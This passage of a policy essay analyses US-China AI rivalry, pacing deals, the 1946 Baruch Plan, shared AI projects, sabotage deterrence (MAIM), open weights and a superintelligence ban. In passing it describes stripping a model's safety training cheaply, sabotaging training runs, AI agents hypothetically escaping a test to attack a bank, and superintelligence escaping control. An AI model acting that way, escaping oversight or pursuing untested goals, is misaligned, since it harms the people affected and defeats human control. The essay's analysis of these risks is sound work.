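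Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Developers fixed a 27-year-old flaw that let attackers remotely crash computers running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. They also fixed a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that the model had found in a single new version of Firefox. But when Anthropic announced the project, more than 99 percent of the flaws were still unfixed. The model could find flaws much faster than people could check and fix them.

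JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) treats the model's ability to find flaws that others had missed as a sign of how much is at stake between the United States and China. As a Glasswing partner, the bank could use the model on its own systems. Most of the world's hospitals, power companies, banks and governments could not, and had to wait for others to send them fixes. The partners named at the launch were all American, and Anthropic's rules would have barred Chinese companies from joining. A private company thus decided whose software to protect first, and few of the people affected had any say.

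Wider access would have protected more systems, but it would also have given more people a tool for breaking into them. Mythos Preview was defensive only because Anthropic controlled who used it, but within weeks Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised users had gained access through one of Anthropic's contractors.

Fixes can help attackers too. GLM-5.3 built its attacks on Firefox from the published fixes, so a fix protects people only once they have installed it. The best open models are six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, so defenders have roughly that long before anyone can download a model as good as theirs. That is plenty of time to update a browser that updates itself, but not the control system of a power station, which may run for years without an update.

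Even so, fixing software flaws is one of the less threatening ways to use a lead. Repairing a flaw in OpenBSD or FFmpeg protects users in Shanghai as much as users in Chicago. Chinese officials might reasonably worry that Americans knew about the flaws first, but they would have less reason to fear the repairs than a new weapon.

### Does a wide lead make a deal easier?

Noahpinion, an American economics newsletter, argues that China is much more likely to cooperate on AI safety if the United States is comfortably ahead, because the Chinese Communist Party seeks power. Anthropic also expects a large lead to help the United States negotiate. *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, a 2026 Lawfare article by Salib and Simon Goldstein, argues, however, that China will not sign a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. It says the United States should therefore be ready to threaten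 to throttle China's AI development, and use the threat to get a deal that limits both countries. The most obvious way to throttle it would be to cut off more of the chips and rented compute that Chinese developers rely on.

A made-up example shows how the threat might work. Suppose China's leaders value catching up at 100, lasting second place at 30 and a disaster at 0. They think the race has a 20 percent chance of ending in disaster and otherwise gives them an even chance of catching up. To them, racing is worth

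0.8 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 30) = 52

so they turn down a deal that would keep them second. Throttling would have to cut their chance of catching up to about 11 percent before they signed. If the United States improved its offer until it was worth 50 to them, cutting the chance to 46 percent would be enough.

So both arguments are partly right. A wide lead makes refusing a deal less attractive to China, but the leader may still have to offer more than second place. China's view of the danger matters as much as the size of the lead or the terms of the offer. If its leaders thought racing had a 50 percent chance of ending in disaster, they would accept second place once their chance of catching up fell below about 43 percent.

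Countries have occasionally signed agreements that kept them behind. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted three tons of battleships for every five that the United States and Britain each had. The United States could threaten to outbuild Japan, which it could easily have done, and this threat was similar to throttling. In return, it also promised not to build new fortifications on most of its islands in the western Pacific. The treaty halted a costly race, but Japanese nationalists resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan announced that it would leave. This suggests that a country may accept second place only temporarily.

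A threat to throttle also gives the United States no leverage if it will carry out the threat whatever China does. Amodei wants to negotiate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He has a reason to hold it, since selling more chips would shorten the lead that is supposed to get China to negotiate. But if the controls will stay in place even after a deal, they give China no reason to sign one. Washington would have to threaten something worse or offer to relax an existing rule.

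### Beijing's reply and the two summits

Beijing criticized Amodei's essay rather than treating it as an invitation to cooperate. Stan quotes the commerce ministry as calling it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", and Leicht and Singer report that the foreign ministry accused him of "fearmongering". In the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, the technology policy commentator Xiang Ligang pointed out that Amodei accepts that pacing would eventually need China's cooperation, yet wants to restrict its access to chips and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted in the same newspaper that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models.

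Two days later the same newspaper went further. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) cites Chinese experts who thought Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate wanted to contain China. State media have an obvious interest in saying this, but Xiang's complaint is close to Salib's point that China won't help make its own disadvantage permanent.

In *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, Rapley (2026) offers another explanation for the refusal. Beijing takes many dangers of AI seriously, including cyberattacks, lost jobs and threats to political stability, and has built a formal system to regulate it. But AI that improves itself without human direction does not seem imminent in China, so Chinese officials regard it as an American problem that Americans can solve by slowing down. Singer thinks China's position may change if its companies see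 signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. If Singer is right, a wide lead could delay an agreement, because the country that is behind would see those signs later.

When Xi visited Washington in late September, the US and Chinese governments agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, hold a dialogue on AI in November, and sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) adds that the leaders settled on the term "super intelligence". Stan's *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said a week later that the United States would propose a warning system for AI incidents.

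An incident channel between governments slows nobody down, but it could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese bank, Beijing might think the American government was responsible. A quick, believable explanation could stop it from retaliating. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. Such a channel helps only if the company has noticed the escape and told its government, and the other side believes what it hears.

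Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not gone into how to define it. The two sides would find it hard to limit something they have not defined. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, emphasises an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability".

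The new American rule on rented chips took effect on the day of the meeting. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) describes a warm encounter that left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new restrictions would test the truce between the two countries. Xi still agreed to guardrails, which is mild evidence that a leader can apply pressure and negotiate at the same time. But the meetings were a weak test of whether a lead can win a deal on pacing, because Trump had already rejected a slowdown at home and so had little reason to ask Xi for one.

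## Could the technology be shared, balanced or halted instead?

The United States once offered to give up its lead in a dangerous technology. In January 1946, when the United States had the world's only atomic bombs, Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee to work out how an international body could control atomic energy. Dean Acheson, his deputy, and David Lilienthal, who ran a government power company, led the committee. Its plan, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, appeared that March. Robert Oppenheimer was the most influential of the consultants who wrote it.

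The consultants proposed that a United Nations agency, the Atomic Development Authority, control the world's uranium, own the plants that made bomb material, and do all the research on explosives. Countries could still run power reactors and do other research under licence. The consultants rejected the more obvious solution, a treaty that outlawed atomic bombs and sent inspectors to check. If every country could mine and enrich uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector would have to guess what each government meant to do with it. Under their plan, an inspector who found a government secretly mining uranium would know that it was breaking the rules, whatever it said the uranium was for.

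The Authority would spread its plants among countries, so that none had many more than the others. A government could still seize the plants on its own territory, but everyone would notice, and other countries would have time to respond. The consultants wrongly assumed that they could "denature" reactor fuel to make it useless for bombs (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*).

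### Who would disarm first

Under the committee's plan, the United States would first share enough theory for other delegates to understand the proposal. Once governments had ratified a charter, the Authority would survey and take control of the world's uranium. It would later take over the American plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, the Los Alamos laboratory, the stocks of bomb material and the bombs themselves, on a schedule that governments still had to negotiate. The consultants assured Americans that if the plan broke down, their country would still have the advantage. This gave the Soviet Union good reason to distrust the plan, since foreign surveyors would be examining Soviet territory while American factories went on making bombs.

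President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" and made the plan tougher. On 14 June 1946 he told the new UN Atomic Energy Commission that its members had to choose between "the quick and the dead". Under his version, countries that broke the rules would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. A survey of Soviet resources would come first, and private companies would continue to mine and refine uranium. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) calls the Baruch Plan revolutionary.

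Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order. All countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, which then meant that the United States would disarm first. Each government would punish its own offenders, and the veto would stay.

Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, saw the problem with the order of steps in the American plan. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. In December ten members of the commission voted for the plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

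Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks faced too many obstacles for better diplomacy to have saved them. Stalin had already committed to building a bomb and did not want foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union. Many American officials wanted bombs to defend Europe after their army had gone home, and thought their monopoly would last many years. By the middle of 1946, both governments were negotiating mostly for propaganda. Baruch's long fight over the veto hardly mattered, because the only real punishment for a major power that broke the agreement would have been war.

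A deeper obstacle was that inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have shown American bombers where to strike in the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any monitoring system could have satisfied both sides. They suggest that a deal might have been possible if Stalin had died in 1945, or if the two countries had been equally strong and so had similar things to give up.

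This is only one case, but it is somewhat encouraging. Within months of Hiroshima, the only nuclear power made it official policy to hand its bombs to an international agency, an idea that would have sounded absurd a year earlier. AI would be harder to hand over because private companies own most of it and much of the world already uses it. A country also gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can reliably retaliate, but nobody knows of a point at which more capable AI stops being useful.

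### Who would control a joint AI project?

One model for sharing AI is CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. Each member government pays according to its national income and has one vote on the laboratory's council. A "CERN for AI" would build the most advanced systems for all its members, and no single president or chief executive could direct those systems. If the members also banned rival projects, the laboratory could stop whenever its scientists saw a warning sign. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has called for something similar.

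CERN studies particles and has few secrets worth stealing, but a joint AI laboratory would have to protect its models. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, asks how a laboratory with staff from all over the world could keep spies from taking them. The laboratory might also be slower than the companies it had to compete with. It would not by itself stop anyone else from building AI, and if governments were willing to close their own projects to make room for it, they would already have solved most of the problem.

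Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar prefer the example of Intelsat, which set up the world's satellite telephone and television network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes its history. The United States was far ahead in communications satellites in the early 1960s and could have built the network alone, but chose to share it to win over poorer countries in the Cold War. In 1964 it founded Intelsat with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. An American company managed the system, and votes depended on expected use, which gave the United States 60.1 percent.

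Intelsat's founders agreed that the American share could never fall below 50.5 percent as new members joined. But important decisions needed another 12.5 percent of the votes, and Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5, so the United States had to persuade at least one European country. If members had not agreed after 60 days, some of these decisions needed only another 8.5 percent. The allies accepted this partly because the United States promised to renegotiate. Intelsat already covered the world by 1973, when a new agreement took effect. Under it, the allies capped the American vote at 40 percent and began to take over management.

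MacAskill turned this into a detailed proposal in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which he describes as work in progress. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52 percent of the equity and could carry most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI and whether to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could therefore block any major decision, but would need the support of five other founders to pass one.

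Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and every founder's leaders would have a switch that could turn the centres off. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, and at least six would have to agree before anyone could use it. These safeguards address the risk, present in any voting scheme, that a host government will ignore the vote and seize the building. They would need to hold up even if an American president wanted to remove them, or an ally threatened to turn everything off over an unrelated quarrel.

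Intelsat is a less reassuring precedent for dealing with rivals. The Soviet Union stayed out and started its own network in 1971, which remained tiny, but China is unlikely to be such a minor competitor in AI. Sharing Intelsat's commercial network also took little away from armed forces, because they could build separate satellites, whereas the same AI model can serve a bank and an army. MacAskill would invite China to join the AI project, though not as a founder. He also wants the project to train models with three or ten times as much compute as companies would otherwise use, to put it well ahead. He accepts that this would bring powerful AI sooner, in exchange for more control over its development.

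Bostrom would share ownership through the stock market. Companies would keep building AI, but people and governments everywhere could buy shares, perhaps with a limit of 20 percent for any one country. The host government would regulate the companies and promise not to seize them. This arrangement is close to what already exists, so it could start quickly, and it relies on property law that courts have long enforced. Chinese officials and businesspeople with money in an American company would have a reason not to sabotage it.

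Bostrom also argues that a project open to investors worldwide would be fairer than a national one. On the Gini scale, 0 means that everyone has an equal share and 1 means that one person has everything. He puts world share ownership at about 0.90 to 0.92, and a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else at 0.96. Both distributions are very unequal, and owning shares is different from having control. Three American asset managers already cast about a quarter of the votes in the largest American companies.

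| Model | Who owns it | How they vote | Who would have most control |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Member governments | One vote per country | A majority of members |
| Intelsat in 1964 | Member countries | By expected use | The United States, with some European support |
| MacAskill's project | Governments and other investors | By equity, but only countries vote | The United States, with five other founders for major decisions |
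| Open global investment | Shareholders anywhere | By share, with more votes for some classes | Large shareholders, within limits set by the host government |

The limits a host government imposes could matter more than who owns shares. In June, the American government made Anthropic withdraw its two best models, and it did not need investors' consent. Under Anthropic's present rules, a Chinese firm that bought its shares could profit from its models but would not be allowed to use them. Bostrom accepts that China would probably keep its own projects, but thinks it might pursue them less urgently if it had a stake in the American ones.

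### Deterrence by sabotage

If countries won't share AI, they might still prevent each other from using it to dominate. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a version of this called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A country that tries to build superintelligence alone endangers its rivals if it loses control of it, and can dominate them if it keeps control. Its rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the project, and a government that expects sabotage has less reason to start.

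The rivals would begin with spying and then secretly sabotage training runs, for example by corrupting data or making chips fail. If that did not work, they could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb it, and finally threaten things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors think this standoff already exists, because data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. Burying one would take three to five times as long as building it above ground. To keep the standoff stable, they want governments to explain in advance what would provoke each response, put data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a harmless data centre.

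This plan's great attraction is that it needs no treaty or trust. It would also restrain a democracy as much as a dictatorship. Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who helped write it, have interests of their own. Schmidt, a former head of Google, invests in AI and military technology. Wang ran a company that sold AI services to the Pentagon, and a few months after the paper appeared he joined Meta to lead its work on superintelligence.

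Deterrence requires a line that each side can see the other cross. Other countries can detect a nuclear test because it shakes the ground and leaves radioactive dust, but a company whose AI has begun to improve itself looks from outside like a company doing research. Satellite photos of a data centre don't show whether its chips are training a dangerous model or serving customers. Even with Anthropic's help, METR could not say precisely how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

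Spies might see more than METR did. Hendrycks and colleagues think that one unknown flaw in iPhones or in Slack, an office messaging program, would be enough to spy on most AI companies. But the engineers' messages would not reveal a threshold that the engineers can't locate. A government might attack too early out of nervousness, or complacently wait until the new AI was helping to defend the data centre.

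Timing matters more here than it did with nuclear weapons. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the two cases with a simple formula. Let V be the value of winning, I the cost of attacking, D the damage from retaliation, and π the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be used. A nuclear first strike pays only if

V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Suppose I is 1 and D is 100. If the strike has a 90 percent chance of working, the prize has to be worth about 12. If it has a 10 percent chance, because the enemy has submarines, the prize has to be worth 910. Retaliation keeps the peace because it can come after an attack. The paper assumes that a country with an obedient AGI would completely dominate all others, so nobody could retaliate once the project had succeeded. If that is right, sabotage can deter only if it comes before the project is finished.

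The mildest threats are credible because governments already carry them out. Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel are widely believed to have built, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them within about a year. If one successful attack a year delayed an AI project by three months, the project would still advance at three-quarters of its normal speed.

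The most severe threats would do more damage if carried out, but they are harder to believe. Iran bombed data centres in two Gulf states in March 2026, but neither state has nuclear weapons. A Chinese missile strike on Virginia, or an American one on Inner Mongolia, could start a nuclear war over a training run whose purpose was uncertain. Each government would have to convince the other that it would take that risk.

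*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, points out another difficulty. Security at AI companies would have to fall within a narrow range, strong enough to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing models but weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage the work. A company that reached the highest of RAND's security levels would protect its model weights from China but also remove China's ability to deter it. Beijing might then see better security as preparation for a bid for dominance.

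In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that this kind of deterrence can work only if officials on every side believe in it, and some may not. They also oppose racing, which they accept carries its own risk of escalation. Deterrence would probably be temporary too, because as chips and methods improve, a dangerous project will need fewer machines and be easier to hide. Sabotage may therefore be more useful for buying a year or two in which to negotiate than as a permanent arrangement. Hendrycks and his co-authors don't expect the standoff to last for decades either.

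### Publishing the weights

Open-weight models offer a gentler way to balance power. If anyone can download a model nearly as good as the best, no company can cut a country off from the technology, and a government that wants to spy on its citizens has less of an advantage over them. Independent researchers can examine the model for hidden loyalties, and a hospital can run it without sending patients' records abroad. None of this requires negotiation, and Chinese developers are already releasing open-weight models.

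Equal access to models would not make countries equal, though. Segal reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's computing capacity in large AI clusters and China had 15 percent. American users could therefore run five copies of a free model for every one that Chinese users ran, and most other countries could run very few. The balance also depends on companies continuing to release their models, and a developer would have a strong reason to stop if it thought its next model could give it a decisive advantage.

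The larger problem is misuse. A company can block a dangerous customer from a model it hosts, but it can't recall a model that people have downloaded. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish removed most of the safety training from Meta's largest Llama 2 model with one processor and less than $200. Suppose ten million people can run a model that helps to make a biological weapon, one in a million of them wants to kill a great many people, and each of those ten has a 1 percent chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is nearly 10 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why a small proportion of bad users can matter a great deal when nobody controls access.

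Whether open weights make people safer depends on the field. Defenders can use an open model to find flaws in their own software and then repair them, but there is no comparable way to update the human immune system within a few days. Developers can leave dangerous material out of a model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the data for a medium-sized model. The model then resisted substantial retraining meant to restore that knowledge, but it could still use such information when someone supplied it in a question. Publishing ordinary models therefore seems a reasonable check on concentrated power, but publishing one that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would be very hard to justify.

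### A ban on superintelligence

People who expect superintelligence to escape control see little benefit in sharing it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that developers adjust billions of numbers until an AI system behaves well in training, rather than writing its goals, and that many different goals could produce the same good behaviour. A system much more capable than people could pursue its actual goals in ways that training never tested, and most possible goals leave no particular room for human beings. Engineers usually learn from failures, but people might not survive the first failure with a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody should build one with anything like present methods.

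The Statement on Superintelligence, organised by Tegmark's Future of Life Institute and published in October 2025, requires less agreement about what would go wrong. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. More than 100,000 people have signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and former Obama adviser Susan Rice.

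One advantage of a ban over pacing is that a fixed limit would let a country that is behind catch up while the leader waited at the limit. Under a pacing deal, China might stay second for good, which Chinese commentators say is unacceptable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to calculate how severe the dangers must be before self-interest alone would lead states to choose a moratorium. The choice therefore depends largely on whether governments come to believe in the danger.

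The usual objection to a moratorium is that nobody could check whether others were complying. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that armed forces want the abilities a moratorium would forbid, and that each side would keep working in secret because it suspected the other of doing so. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme after signing.

In November 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a draft agreement that tries to answer this objection. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what outside researchers think GPT-4 used, and require monitoring of every group of more than 16 H100 chips or their equivalent. An H100 in practice performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At that rate 16 of them would need five years to reach the limit, so small users could be left unmonitored.

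However, a thousand hidden chips could do the same work in a month. They would draw about 1.4 megawatts, roughly as much as a thousand American homes, and that load would be easy to conceal in an industrial district. Inspectors would have to count new chips and also find the ones smugglers have already taken to China. A frontier training run with hundreds of thousands of chips would be far harder to hide, so a ban could probably stop the largest projects years before it could reliably stop small ones.

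Better methods would gradually weaken any fixed limit on compute. If researchers need only a third as much compute each year to get the same result, after three years a permitted run can do what once took 27 times as much. MIRI's draft therefore restricts research into better methods too. Such research is harder to detect than chips and power lines, and a government with the power to forbid mathematical research could easily abuse it.

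AI might help with inspection. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could examine a company's code on the spot and report only whether it followed the rules, so no foreign official would see any secrets. Rendall and colleagues also say that AGI could help monitor arms agreements. This might ease the conflict between openness and security that defeated the Baruch Plan, but each side would first have to be satisfied that the other had not made the AI inspector secretly loyal to it.

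Someone would also have to enforce the ban. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that countries should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke such an agreement, even one in a country that had not signed it. MAIM depends on the same threat and carries the same danger of war. A treaty would make the threat easier to understand, because the trigger would be a number of chips rather than a guess about a rival's intentions. If the ban succeeded, the world would lose the medicines and other benefits that superintelligence might have brought, and much of that loss would fall on people with incurable diseases.

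### The view from outside the Western camp

Most of these plans come from Americans or Britons, and they usually give China a choice between joining late and being deterred. China has its own proposals. Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 asserts all countries' equal right to develop AI, and opposes forming exclusive groups or using technological monopolies to hold others back. In July 2025 Li Qiang, China's premier, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be headquartered in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

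China's argument appeals to countries that have no frontier company. China promises them training, shared standards and free models, and Chinese developers do publish models that these countries can use. The proposals also suit China. An organisation in Shanghai would help to spread Chinese technology, and a rule against technological barriers would conflict with American export controls. The emphasis on sovereignty leaves each government free to use AI on its own citizens as it likes. The proposals deal much more with access to AI than with binding limits on the most powerful systems.

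Beijing has its own worries about AI. In *Why China Will Rule AI*, Gardels (2026) quotes a September article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. Chen's first concern is that hostile forces will use AI to spread rumours and threaten the political system. He also cites Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model as signs that cyberattacks are becoming cheap and automatic.

Gardels, editor of the American magazine *Noema*, thinks open societies are less able than China to control AI. Their scientists and legislators argue without reaching a decision, while China's Communist Party can tell companies what to do and will not tolerate a machine that threatens its rule. This seriously challenges the case for a democratic lead, since a government that could halt a project in a day would be valuable in an emergency. But the same government can order a project to hurry, and officials may hide bad news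 from it, as Soviet officials hid the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk. Gardels also notes that in China an "aligned" AI means one that follows the Party, which would make it easier for the state to misuse.

Most countries would not lead under any of these plans. The Belgian Congo supplied much of the uranium for the first atomic bombs, but its people had no say in the debate over the Baruch Plan. Something similar could happen with AI. MacAskill would reserve 10 percent of his project's equity for countries that agree not to train frontier models, half of it in equal shares and half by population. India, with more than a sixth of the world's people, would get about 0.9 percent. New Zealand, one of the eight smaller founders, would get about twice as much if those founders divided their 15 percent equally. MacAskill admits that his list of founders is unjust to most of the world, but defends it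 as the only kind the United States might accept.

These countries have different interests from the two leaders. They want access that a foreign government can't withdraw, a share of the income, and protection from accidents they did nothing to cause. Segal counts 40 notable AI models from the United States in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe, so few countries can hope to get these things by building their own models. Some may fear an American monopoly as much as a Chinese one. Patell and Guest use the word "trampling" for the fear that a country with overwhelming AI would end another's existence as a state, and an ally can feel that fear too.

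Such countries have many votes at the United Nations but limited power. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted by 117 to two to approve a panel of 40 scientists to assess AI, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American government had already told the United Nations that it rejected central international control of AI. The panel can publish evidence, which may help governments with few experts, but it can't inspect laboratories.

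Britain is seeking an agreement that both leaders would sign. In a speech published by the UK Prime Minister's Office on 30 November 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Andy Burnham calls on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 is a better place to start than a group of Western allies because it includes the United States, China, India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa. The compact would not require anyone to hand over a model or accept second place.

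Making such a text easier to sign may reduce its effect. In 2023 China and the United States both signed Britain's Bletchley Declaration on the risks of AI, and their companies went on competing. Britain and the United States both refused to sign the next major statement, in Paris in 2025. Britain has an interest in being the broker, since it has a respected testing institute but no frontier company of its own (Google DeepMind is in London but belongs to an American firm). Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, although a parliamentary committee asked for such a law in September. The promise of independent checks is the part of the text most worth negotiating over. Giving outside inspectors a right to enter data centres and AI companies would begin to build the verification system that a pacing deal or a ban would need. But rivals would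 learn very little if each government could choose its own inspectors and keep their findings secret.
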